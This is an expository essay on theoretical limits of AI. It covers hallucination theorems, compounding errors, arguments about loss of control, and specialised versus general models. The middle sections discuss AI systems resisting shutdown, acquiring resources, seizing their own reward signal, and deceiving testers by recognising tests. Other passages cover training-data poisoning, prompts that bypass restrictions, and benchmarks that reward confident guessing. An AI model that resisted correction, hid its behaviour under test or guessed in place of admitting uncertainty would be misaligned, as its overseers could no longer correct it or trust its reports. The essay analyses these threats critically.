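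### Generating and recognising valid statements

The original theorem did not cover prompts or the answer "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, included both. They derived the result about facts that appear only once in the training data from a more general one, based on the idea that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

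Suppose that the plausible statements consist of a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and that the training text is free of errors. Now construct a yes-or-no test in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count its answer as "valid" whenever it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is:

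generation error ≥ 2 × test error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text they make up. It is a weak measure of miscalibration, and ordinary training on text tends to make it small.

A model can fail the test by accepting false statements. Each one adds 1/(2|E|) to the test error, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. A model can also fail by rejecting valid statements that people do write. If δ is small, the model still places about the right total probability below the threshold. Valid statements there can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, since none has probability above 1/|E|, so the rest must fall on errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

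For each person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid responses to errors, |V|/|E|, is only about 0.5 per cent. In Kalai and colleagues' example, if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text, should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of them. The full theorem also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from this minimum, where N is the number of training examples. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is about 19 per cent for a billion examples but below 8 per cent for a million.

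The same theorem covers errors that come from a badly chosen model. Until the 1990s, many language models predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the "she" or "he" is too far back. If both are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. A better design can remove this kind of error without hand-written rules. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", whereas DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D.

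Some errors have other causes. Training text contains falsehoods that a model can copy, and a model may answer an unusual question wrongly because the question resembles a common one. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.

They also state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Anyone could build a system that answers from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be a very badly calibrated model of how people write. The pressure on models to invent birthdays comes from the goal of imitating the whole distribution of text, so a developer who gives up that goal can avoid the theorem's conclusion.

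### Scores that reward guessing

Developers train language models further, partly to stop them inventing things, but the models still do. Kalai and colleagues attributed this to the tests. Under the usual scoring, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right is then worth 0.3 points on average, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way. They proposed stating a penalty for wrong answers in each question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points.

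*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version, adds an experiment with 4,326 factual questions and four leading models released in 2025. With a consistency check, each model answered twice, compared its answers and declined to respond if they disagreed. The check reduced both errors and correct answers in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated a penalty for wrong answers, the check improved the scores. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, and would have done better to decline every question. This is evidence that those models were overconfident, though the researchers did not design the experiment to rank them.

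The incentive argument is plausible, but nobody has shown how much hallucination it explains. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the theory attributes hallucination to both missing ability and rewarded guessing, but doesn't separate the two experimentally. The paper's pre-registered design compares requests about obscure but real works with requests that have no answer. A model is about equally able to retrieve a reference in both cases, but the honest response differs.

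A model can make fewer errors by declining to answer some questions, but it then withholds correct answers too. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25 per cent of the time when it answers everything. To bring errors down to 5 per cent, it has to withhold 52 per cent of its correct answers, because its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones sharply enough. Out of 100 questions, it would answer 36 correctly instead of 75. Kalavasis and colleagues, among other theorists, have proved a related trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

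### Inevitability by diagonalisation

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reached a more sweeping conclusion without using probability. They treat a language model as a computable function, meaning that a program can calculate its output for every input. They represent the truth as another computable function, f, which assigns exactly one correct answer to every input. By their definition, a model hallucinates if at every stage of its training it differs from f on at least one input.

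The proof adapts Georg Cantor's argument that no list can contain all the real numbers. It starts with a list of every model in some set at every stage of its training, which must be a list that a program could produce, and a list of all possible inputs. It then defines f so that, for each number i, the correct answer to input i differs from model i's answer. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one input. In a variation, f differs at input i from all the models up to number i, so each model is wrong about infinitely many inputs. All existing language models belong to a suitable list, because they all finish within a certain kind of time limit. A further theorem applies the construction to any single computable model.

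The proof starts with a list of models and then builds f to contradict them, so the theorem does not show that any model must be wrong about chemistry, or about any other truth fixed beforehand. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and acknowledges that it needs a true function defined outside the list of models. The paper also concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", which does not follow, because infinitely many inputs can still make up a tiny share of the inputs that people use. If a model's errors all occurred on questions longer than a million pages, nobody would see one. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this point in its title and also proves a stronger impossibility result, in which every model fails under the same definition of acceptable answers.

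Xu and colleagues recognise that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, and that their theorem about single models does not apply to one that receives information about f from outside its training examples, such as from a database. They still conclude that nobody should use language models automatically for safety-critical decisions without external aids. That may be good advice, but the proof does not establish an error rate that would support it.

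The construction also works for hand-written programs, since it applies to any list of programs that always give an answer. But a programmer who knows the rule for f can write it down, whereas a learner that sees only examples has to infer it, and no single learner can infer every computable rule.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) frames the problem in terms of coverage, meaning how large a set of questions a system can be guaranteed to answer correctly. A system that may decline to answer can avoid all errors by always declining, so avoiding errors is not a useful goal by itself.

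### Do errors compound?

The results so far concern single answers, but Goldfeder and colleagues complain that the errors of language models compound. They rely on an argument by their co-author Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. A language model produces text one piece at a time. On a slide from a 2024 lecture, LeCun states that if each piece has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n pieces is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. This is the earlier formula for reliability over repeated uses, applied to pieces of text. At e = 0.001, about 37 per cent of answers of 1,000 pieces are free of error, and only about one in 22,000 answers of 10,000 pieces is.

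The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant, and that no later step can repair one. If a check catches 99 per cent of errors and the system redoes each faulty step, the effective error rate falls from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred thousand, and about 99 per cent of thousand-step runs end correctly. Running a program's tests or confirming that a sum balances can provide such a check. LeCun's formula is closer to the truth where nothing reveals the mistake, or where the check tends to miss the same mistakes as the system. Extra steps can even improve accuracy, as they did when DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word before counting.

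Measurements of longer tasks support the same conclusion. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. In May 2026 METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. These estimates are rough. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks.

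A falling error rate could also produce this growth, so the growth does not refute the formula. But it counts against the expectation that compounding errors would keep language models from long tasks. Still, a model that finishes half of its tasks is far from reliable by engineering standards. If failures arrived at a constant rate, as LeCun's formula assumes, a model that succeeded on half of all 16-hour tasks would reach 99 per cent success only on tasks of about 14 minutes.

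### Whether hand-programming avoids these errors

A hand-written program cannot give a birthday that its programmers never learned, or predict a disease more accurately than the blood reading allows. If it has to carry out a thousand steps that each fail once in a thousand times, it completes them all without error no more often than a learned system would. Most of these theorems therefore limit what anyone can do with missing information, and replacing a learned system with written rules does not remove those limits.

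When a date is missing, a database returns "no record" because a programmer decided that it should, whereas a base model completes the sentence with a likely date. This is an advantage of the database, but developers can also train or equip a learned system to decline. In either case, users get no answer when the system declines.

Hand-programming has its clearest advantage when people already know the rule. In the sample bound, the number of examples grows without limit as the permitted error rate approaches zero, whereas a correct program for multiplying whole numbers needs no examples and is right for every pair of numbers that fits in the machine. None of these theorems implies that a learned system must get multiplication wrong, but none guarantees that it will always be right. Partial knowledge of the rule reduces the number of examples a learner needs. If engineers know enough to narrow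 the 2^100 candidates in the earlier example to 2^20, the number falls from about 83,000 to about 28,000. But for some tasks, such as translation, nobody can write a complete rule.

People can also combine the methods. Kalai and Vempala's analysis supports having a language model consult a database of facts as it writes, even if the database contains only facts from the training data. A model can also pass a multiplication to a calculator, and the result will be exact if the model uses the calculator when it should and copies the numbers correctly.

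## Theoretical arguments that generality invites loss of control

The argument from loss of control is about systems that would interfere with attempts to correct them. A language model that invents a birthday does not prevent people from correcting it, and theorems about error rates do not show whether systems that would interfere are likely. People have made the argument since the first years of electronic computing, but its early versions had little to do with generality.

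### Turing and Wiener

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) said that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so he thought people should expect them to take control at some stage. These advantages might enable machines to take control, but they don't explain why machines would do so.

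Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), came closer to explaining how people could lose control. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the assumption that people can always redirect a machine because they made it. His main example was IBM's checkers (draughts) program, which scored moves by weighted features, such as the value of pieces gained. It sometimes stopped playing to work out which weights best matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener wrote that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers.

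Speed also makes control harder, because a machine may finish its task before the people who built it understand it, even if they eventually would. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but not know when to use it. For example, if a factory's program maximises the output of bottles, unsold stock may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

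Wiener also worried about badly stated objectives. A machine that learned to conduct a nuclear war would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game left out something the country cared about, the machine might choose a strategy that won under those rules but led to the country's destruction.

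These examples all involve narrow machines, so they give reasons for caution about fast learning systems of any breadth, but little reason to think that a narrow one is safer. Wiener's operators also lose control only in a mild sense, since nothing in the bottle factory stops the owner from turning the machine off. Wiener compared machines with slaves and remarked that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, but he did not explain what would lead a capable machine to resist.

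### Shared sub-goals

The usual explanation today is that resistance would be useful to a system whatever its goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that unless designers explicitly counteract these tendencies, sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. With some exceptions, they will also tend to prevent changes to their utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is.

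The argument does not require the system to have emotions or malice. Suppose that a system's only goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. More computers would speed up the search, while a shutdown or a new goal would end it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, speculated that such a system might consume the Earth to build computers. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more general. He argued that a few sub-goals serve a wide range of final goals, and that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence. If he is right, making a system more intelligent does not by itself make its goals more benign.

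*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems blog, rejected the argument. It interprets Omohundro as describing existing kinds of systems, so that a computer with the goal of winning at chess would threaten anything in its way. Under that interpretation, the claim is plainly false. Stockfish has played to win for many years without acquiring a processor, because it considers only chess moves. It has no representation of its power supply and no action that could affect it.

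Much therefore depends on what "sufficiently advanced" means. To prevent its own shutdown, a system must represent that people can shut it down, predict that they might, and be able to stop them. General-purpose systems are more likely to meet these conditions, because they learn from text about computers, companies and people, and because users connect them to tools. Wiener's examples lack this link to generality. The link isn't strict, because a narrow system whose only task was to manage a computer network could also meet the conditions.

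### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) stated part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They described an agent's surroundings as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy yields as much reward over time as possible.

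A robot at a fork can go left, where someone will switch it off, or right, where it can choose to end up in the kitchen, the workshop or the garden. If we draw a reward for each of these four outcomes independently at random from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the optimal policy goes right in three cases out of four. With 99 outcomes on the right, it would go right in 99 cases out of 100.

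The paper uses "power" to mean roughly how well an optimal policy can do from a given state, averaged over many possible rewards. In the same example, if the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the outcome on the left is worth 0.5 on average, and the best of the three on the right is worth 0.75.

The theorem relies on symmetry, so it does not require rewards to be drawn independently. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward is on the right. More generally, suppose the options that one action leaves open include a relabelled copy of those that a second action leaves open. Then, under certain conditions on how much the agent values later rewards, the first action is at least as good as the second for half or more of the relabellings of any reward function.

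This result concerns how many reward functions favour keeping options open, not how often training produces a system that follows one of them. Developers choose rewards deliberately, and someone who wants the robot to accept a shutdown will look for one of the six assignments that favour going left. A trained network is also not an optimal policy. Training uses the reward to adjust the network's weights, and the resulting network may pursue something else or have no stable goal.

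The theorem also uses "power" in a weak sense. A chess player who keeps her pieces mobile has more of it, and the theorem doesn't distinguish that from seizing a data centre. It still answers the common objection that only a creature with a survival instinct would avoid being switched off, because the robot has no such instinct and still goes to the right under most of the possible rewards.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

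In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at tasks). He uses AGI, which usually stands for artificial general intelligence, as an abbreviation for these three properties. He classifies a self-driving car as strong only in autonomy, GPT-4 only in generality and AlphaFold only in intelligence. Humans have all three, and he argues that machines that also had all three at or above the level of top experts could replace people altogether.

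Part of Aguirre's argument is that general systems are less predictable than narrow ones. A chess program that beats its programmers produces results they did not foresee, but it will go on playing chess. People may also fail to predict what kinds of thing a general system will do. Aguirre adds that developers do not know how to make a system care about what people want, and he accepts the argument about shared sub-goals.

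He then argues that control would fail even without open resistance. He asks the reader to imagine a chief executive whose employees all work a hundred times faster than she does, and says a person in charge of a superintelligent system would be even worse off, like "a fern controlling General Motors". He supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics. In his paraphrase, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the controlled system has degrees of freedom. He admits that the formal results in this area are less thorough than those in pure mathematics. The law also doesn't show that control is as hopeless as the fern comparison implies. Engineers can control a power station without a dial for every molecule of steam, because they need to hold only a few quantities within limits. To control a superintelligent system this way, people would have to be able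 to name those few quantities and measure them reliably.

The argument also depends on competition. A company or an army whose rivals use faster systems will hand over more decisions to its own, until the person nominally in charge only clicks "yes, go ahead". This can happen without the system disobeying anyone. Its operators could stop it but believe they would fall behind their rivals if they did, so they have lost control only in a looser sense than usual. Aguirre thinks autonomous systems of roughly human ability might be manageable, as people more or less are, but expects competition and self-improvement to take them well beyond that level. He also expects an obedient AGI to raise the risk of war, because rival states would see it as a threat.

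#### Limits and liability

His proposals are stricter for systems that combine more of the three properties. In the table below, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Tier | Kind of system | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
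| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limit on the risk of major harm, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either computing cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

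The caps are 10^27 arithmetic operations for training and 10^20 operations a second for running a system. By Aguirre's figures, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, or about a fiftieth of the training cap. Training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as many as GPT-4, or about a five-millionth of the cap. The rules would not affect most narrow tools.

He proposes to enforce the caps through hardware, because only a few companies make the specialised chips. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key and would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working. The governor could also check where a chip was by timing its replies, since no signal travels faster than light.

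Liability would come sooner than regulation. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would face strict liability, so they would answer for harm even without proof of fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so every company responsible for the system could be liable, and the companies would have to divide it among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive, well below the computing caps, or safe and controllable. Aguirre hopes that companies would then hold off on building full AGI until they could make it trustworthy.

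He acknowledges that the caps would weaken with time. He cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable systems, a developer who stayed at the cap for five years could end up with a system that would take nearly a hundred times as much computation to build today. He therefore wants an international agency that could lower the cap.

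A more basic difficulty is that the three properties are hard to separate. Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. He would exempt a system for being passive only if it stayed passive after modest modification. Many language models would fail that test, because people can easily turn them into agents.

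### Removing knowledge or removing agency

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe two ways an agent can acquire a goal its developers did not intend. In misspecification, the stated goal has loopholes, as laws do, and a capable agent finds them. In misgeneralisation, the agent behaves well throughout training and testing because its learned goal happens to match the intended one in those settings, but the two goals diverge later. They also cite a theoretical result that the best strategy for an agent that can seize control of its own reward signal is to do so and protect itself, because this maximises its reward.

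A bad goal is dangerous only if the agent has the means to act on it. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest restricting an agent's knowledge, its abilities or how far ahead it can plan. A system that has learned only about proteins has no information about its operators, their off switch or the computer it runs on, so it cannot plan to get round them.

That argument is strongest for systems like AlphaFold, which developers trained on one kind of data from the start. It is much weaker for a specialised model that began as a general language model, which usually still knows a great deal about people and computers. It is also weaker when the specialism is itself dangerous. Bengio and colleagues list persuasion, programming and cybersecurity among the dangerous capabilities, and any of these could be a specialist's whole job. A system trained only to find flaws in software would still know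 a good deal about getting past a computer's defences. Bengio and colleagues offer narrowing as a way to reduce the danger, and they concede that some people may deliberately release a self-preserving system even if safer designs exist.

Their main proposal, Scientist AI, removes agency but keeps the breadth. One part, a world model, would generate theories that explain the available data. The other would answer questions by estimating how probable each answer is, taking into account uncertainty about which theory is right. Training would reward accurate probabilities and would never depend on the system's effects on the world. Researchers could use such a system to generate hypotheses and design experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for an agent, blocking any proposed action whose estimated probability of causing harm was too high.

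Bengio and colleagues recognise that a system that only answers questions can still influence events. A published election forecast can change how people vote, and a system rewarded for correct forecasts might learn to make self-fulfilling ones. They propose asking the system for predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect. They also take precautions against agency emerging inside the system by accident. They expect more computing power to make Scientist AI safer, because its training objective has a single best solution, which more computation should approximate more closely. But they present all this as a research plan, without equations, and a real network may approach that solution unevenly, with its worst errors on the unfamiliar questions for which people most need a guardrail.

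### Services and the pressure towards agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had already questioned whether broad ability requires a single general-purpose agent. He described an alternative called comprehensive AI services, in which developers automate the separate tasks of building AI, such as collecting data, designing models and testing them. Each task can go to a system with a bounded job and limited time and computing power. Some of these services would help produce new ones, so the range of abilities could keep growing. AI would then improve through the research process as a whole, without any one system rewriting itself or pursuing its own goals across the world.

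This is a serious reply to the claim that powerful AI must be a single agent. It also supports the argument from sufficiency, which depends on narrow systems working together. Aguirre, who cites Drexler, wants developers to combine AI components with ordinary software in ways that people can monitor, and he accepts that the combined system could be highly general and capable. But a system made of safe parts can still be unsafe. If a planning service sends tasks to a programming service, and a third service approves the results, the three together may pursue a goal over many steps even though none of them does so alone. Human checks between services provide much of the safety in Drexler's scheme, but they also make it slow.

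That slowness is central to an objection by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, who argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that developers who start with tools will face pressure to turn them into agents. A tool that only recommends actions has to wait for a person to read and approve each one, so a competitor who lets the system act will usually get more done. Agents may also become better at thinking, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and when to stop can learn more from the same resources.

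The industry has moved the way Gwern predicted. Aguirre describes leading companies as concentrating on autonomous general-purpose agents, as do Bengio and colleagues. But the commercial pressure to build agents can change, because it also depends on who pays when something goes wrong. Aguirre designed his liability rules to change the incentives Gwern describes by making agents more expensive for their developers.

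### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute an earlier step in the argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing, but argue that a capable system gains dangerous power only if people give it access to money, machinery or decisions, or fail to protect those things. Many writers on superintelligence assume that very capable systems will get power, and so concentrate on giving them the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor put little trust in this approach and would rather limit the systems' power.

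They don't want a person to approve every action, because either that person ends up approving actions without checking them or a competitor with weaker safeguards wins. They recommend methods from other branches of engineering. One is to give a system access only to what its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege. Monitors can also alert a person when the system behaves in ways its operators don't expect, and circuit breakers can stop operations automatically when some measure crosses a threshold. These methods answer Wiener's worry about speed better than Aguirre's image of the fern suggests. In a nuclear reactor, narrow automated controls handle whatever is too fast for people, who still control the plant.

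The essay also argues that organisations would not give a reckless system important work. In its example, a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores the traffic laws, and its owners shut it down and redesign it long before anyone would put it in charge of a factory. One objection is that a system might behave well during testing because it recognises the test. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that testers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to help them. Their argument that trust is built gradually also assumes that early failures are small and happen where they can do little harm. Some agent incidents of 2026 cast doubt on that assumption.

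This disagreement rests on a judgement about how far AI can surpass people who have AI tools. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. If they are wrong about persuasion, limiting a system's access protects less than they suppose, because the system could persuade an operator to lift the limits. Aguirre's chief executive is in a stronger position if they are right, since she also has fast and capable assistants.

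Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, before further measurements resolved the question. The comparison is slightly flawed, because astronomers knew which measurements would settle the matter. They disagree more sharply with Aguirre on policy. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose keeping powerful AI in few hands, because that concentrates power and makes society less resilient, while Aguirre's caps and licences depend on central control. They acknowledge that the openness they prefer could be dangerous if superintelligent systems prove possible and hard to control.

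### Whether narrow systems are safe

Loss of control in the strong sense, where a system resists correction, does seem to need more knowledge and a wider range of actions than most narrow systems have, but other dangers do not. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices in the United States collapsed and largely recovered within minutes, and automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. Trading programs do a very limited job but, like Wiener's machines, act faster than anyone can follow. Exchanges responded by adding new circuit breakers and did not replace the programs with broader or narrower ones.

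Misuse is a separate problem from loss of control. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a model that proposes molecules for new medicines. The model normally avoided molecules it predicted would be toxic. When the researchers made it favour them instead, it proposed many it predicted would be highly poisonous, including known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make the substances, and anyone who wanted to use such a list would still have to obtain materials, synthesise a compound and check whether the prediction was right.

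The drug-discovery model stayed under its operators' control. It did what they asked, and they could have stopped it at any moment. The danger would come from an operator with bad intentions, and a more obedient system would serve that person better. A more general model might also help that person with more of the steps, but the drug-discovery model was dangerous because it was so good at one task.

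Misuse requires different defences, because an off switch is useless when the operator who controls it is the threat. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to stop misuse outside the model, for example by screening purchases of dangerous biological materials, because a model often cannot distinguish a harmful request from a legitimate one. Aguirre also wants restrictions on the release of powerful models, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they can download and modify. As an exception to his own tiers, he would probably place an expert system for virology in a higher one, even if it were narrow and passive.

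## Do narrow tools suffice? Specialised and general models compared

People who want to avoid the dangers of general-purpose systems by building narrow ones have to show that the narrow ones can do the work. The argument from sufficiency assumes that they can do it as well as general ones, or well enough. Researchers have tested specialised models against general ones in medicine, laboratory science and programming. For language models, many of the results count against the claim that specialists do as well, but they are much less informative about what counts as well enough.

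### The case for specialisation

El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the European Union's AI Act restricts some specialised models more than general ones. They compare this to giving a family doctor more freedom than an eye surgeon to operate on eyes. Their case against generality draws on computer security, engineering, economics and sociology.

The security argument against general models is that developers make them by training very large networks on mixed text from across the web, which attackers can poison by planting malicious documents. The usual defence is to discard data that look unlike the rest. However, in a model with many parameters, honest data already differ from one another in so many ways that planted data do not stand out. A longer input also gives users more room to write prompts that bypass a model's restrictions. But much of this risk comes from size and open data,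 and a narrow system can have both. El-Mhamdi and colleagues themselves mention recommendation systems, in which fake accounts have gained enormous influence over what billions of people see.

Their engineering argument is stronger. Engineers divide a complicated system into modules that each do one job, so that they can test, replace or even prove correct one module without touching the others. SHA-256 only computes a short fingerprint of any file, so cryptographers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and nearly all modern software relies on it. It is also easy to give a module only the access it needs, a principle called least privilege, since a model that only translates doesn't need the webcam or the file system.

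The economic argument for specialised tools comes from Adam Smith, who described how a pin factory produced more by splitting the work into eighteen operations, and from David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. Ricardo showed that a weaker producer can still be worth employing when a rival is better at everything, because the rival gains by concentrating on what it does best. His argument depends on the rival having limited time, but a company with a better general model can run another copy, so a narrow competitor needs to be cheaper to run.

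The sociological argument concerns power more than performance. Specialised trades form bodies that set common standards, as the World Wide Web Consortium does for web pages. A single provider of everything resembles a company town, where the employer also owned the houses and ran the shops and the school. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that such towns declined partly because one company could not do all those jobs well at once.

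These advantages don't guarantee that a specialist will outscore a generalist in the specialist's own subject. Goldfeder and colleagues make the bolder claim that it will, because limited resources favour specialists in nature, in markets and in machine learning. They think even humans are specialists. Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player in history, plays far worse than programs that are not particularly hard to write. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that real brains have too little of each to handle more than a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

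Their position depends on separating the knowledge that designers build into a system about its subject (domain knowledge) from the decision to spend the system's data and computing power on that subject alone (domain focus). They expect only domain focus to keep its value as computing gets cheaper.

### Two theorems that pull in opposite directions

Goldfeder and colleagues support the value of specialisation with the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no learning method is best on all problems. Suppose a rule answers yes or no for each of ten inputs, and a learner has seen the answers for eight. The last two answers could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in the fourth. If all four cases are equally likely, it averages one right out of two, which is no better than tossing a coin.

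The theorem rules out a machine that learns every possible rule well. But nearly all possible rules are random lists of answers that nobody would want to learn. Translation, driving and protein folding are a tiny and unusual share of these rules, so one method could be the best at all of them if it did worse on the random lists. The theorem also compares methods of learning, so it does not imply that a system trained on two tasks will do worse at each than a system trained on one.

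Goldfeder and colleagues get closer to that conclusion with a separate argument, that a system that uses a finite amount of energy on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many. This is reasonable, but real general-purpose systems cover finitely many tasks, and learning one task can help with another. They accept that training on several tasks helps when the tasks share an underlying structure. When tasks compete for the network's capacity, training on all of them can make performance worse, an effect researchers call negative transfer.

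Stein's paradox, which the statistician Charles Stein discovered in the 1950s, seems to favour generality. Suppose that someone measures k quantities once each, and that the measurement errors are independent and follow the same bell curve with variance σ². The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. If k is at least three, another set of estimates has a lower total expected squared error whatever the true values are, even if the quantities have nothing to do with one another. One way to get such estimates is to multiply every measurement by

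1 − (k − 2)σ²/S

where S is the sum of the squares of all the measurements. If ten quantities are all truly zero and σ² is 1, this reduces the total expected squared error from 10 to 2.

The formula reduces the total expected squared error but can make an individual estimate worse. If nine of the quantities are zero and the tenth is 10, the total falls only from 10 to about 9.4, while the error for the tenth rises from 1 to about 1.7, because the formula pulls every estimate towards zero. Someone who cares only about the tenth quantity should use its measurement unadjusted. Similarly, a hospital that wants accurate X-ray readings gains nothing from a lower average error across X-rays, contracts and chess.

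El-Mhamdi and colleagues discuss the paradox as an argument against their own position, but they overstate it. They omit the point about totals and write as if pooling could improve on any specialised estimator. It cannot improve on a rule that always guesses 5 when every true value is 5. They reply to the paradox that pooling may need far more computation, and that a pooled collection is easier to poison and may reveal private information. These are good practical points, but neither theorem settles whether broad training helps or harms on the tasks people care about, so we have to look at experiments.

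### Tests in science and medicine

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models on 1,116 questions from chemistry, biology and materials science. Each question comes with the kind of evidence a laboratory produces, such as a spectrum or a microscope image, and the answer has to follow from it. The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3 per cent and the four science-specialised ones 25.0 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 54.9 per cent.

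The gap is large, but it is weak evidence about specialisation itself. All four specialised models belong to the Intern series, because few science models can read images as the test requires. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of specialising from differences in size, training and settings. Most of the team work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among the general ones, although models from Google and OpenAI took the top places. The test shows that a leading general model is the best choice among these for such questions, but not how well an equally large and well-made science model would do.

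Matched pairs give a fairer comparison. In *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared general models that handle both images and text with medical models from the same families, mostly of similar size. They tested 18 models on 12 public datasets, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and tissue slides. As supplied, the medical models were about 7 percentage points more accurate at answering questions about images (95 per cent confidence interval 1 to 12 points). They also had a small lead in diagnosis, but it could have been due to chance.

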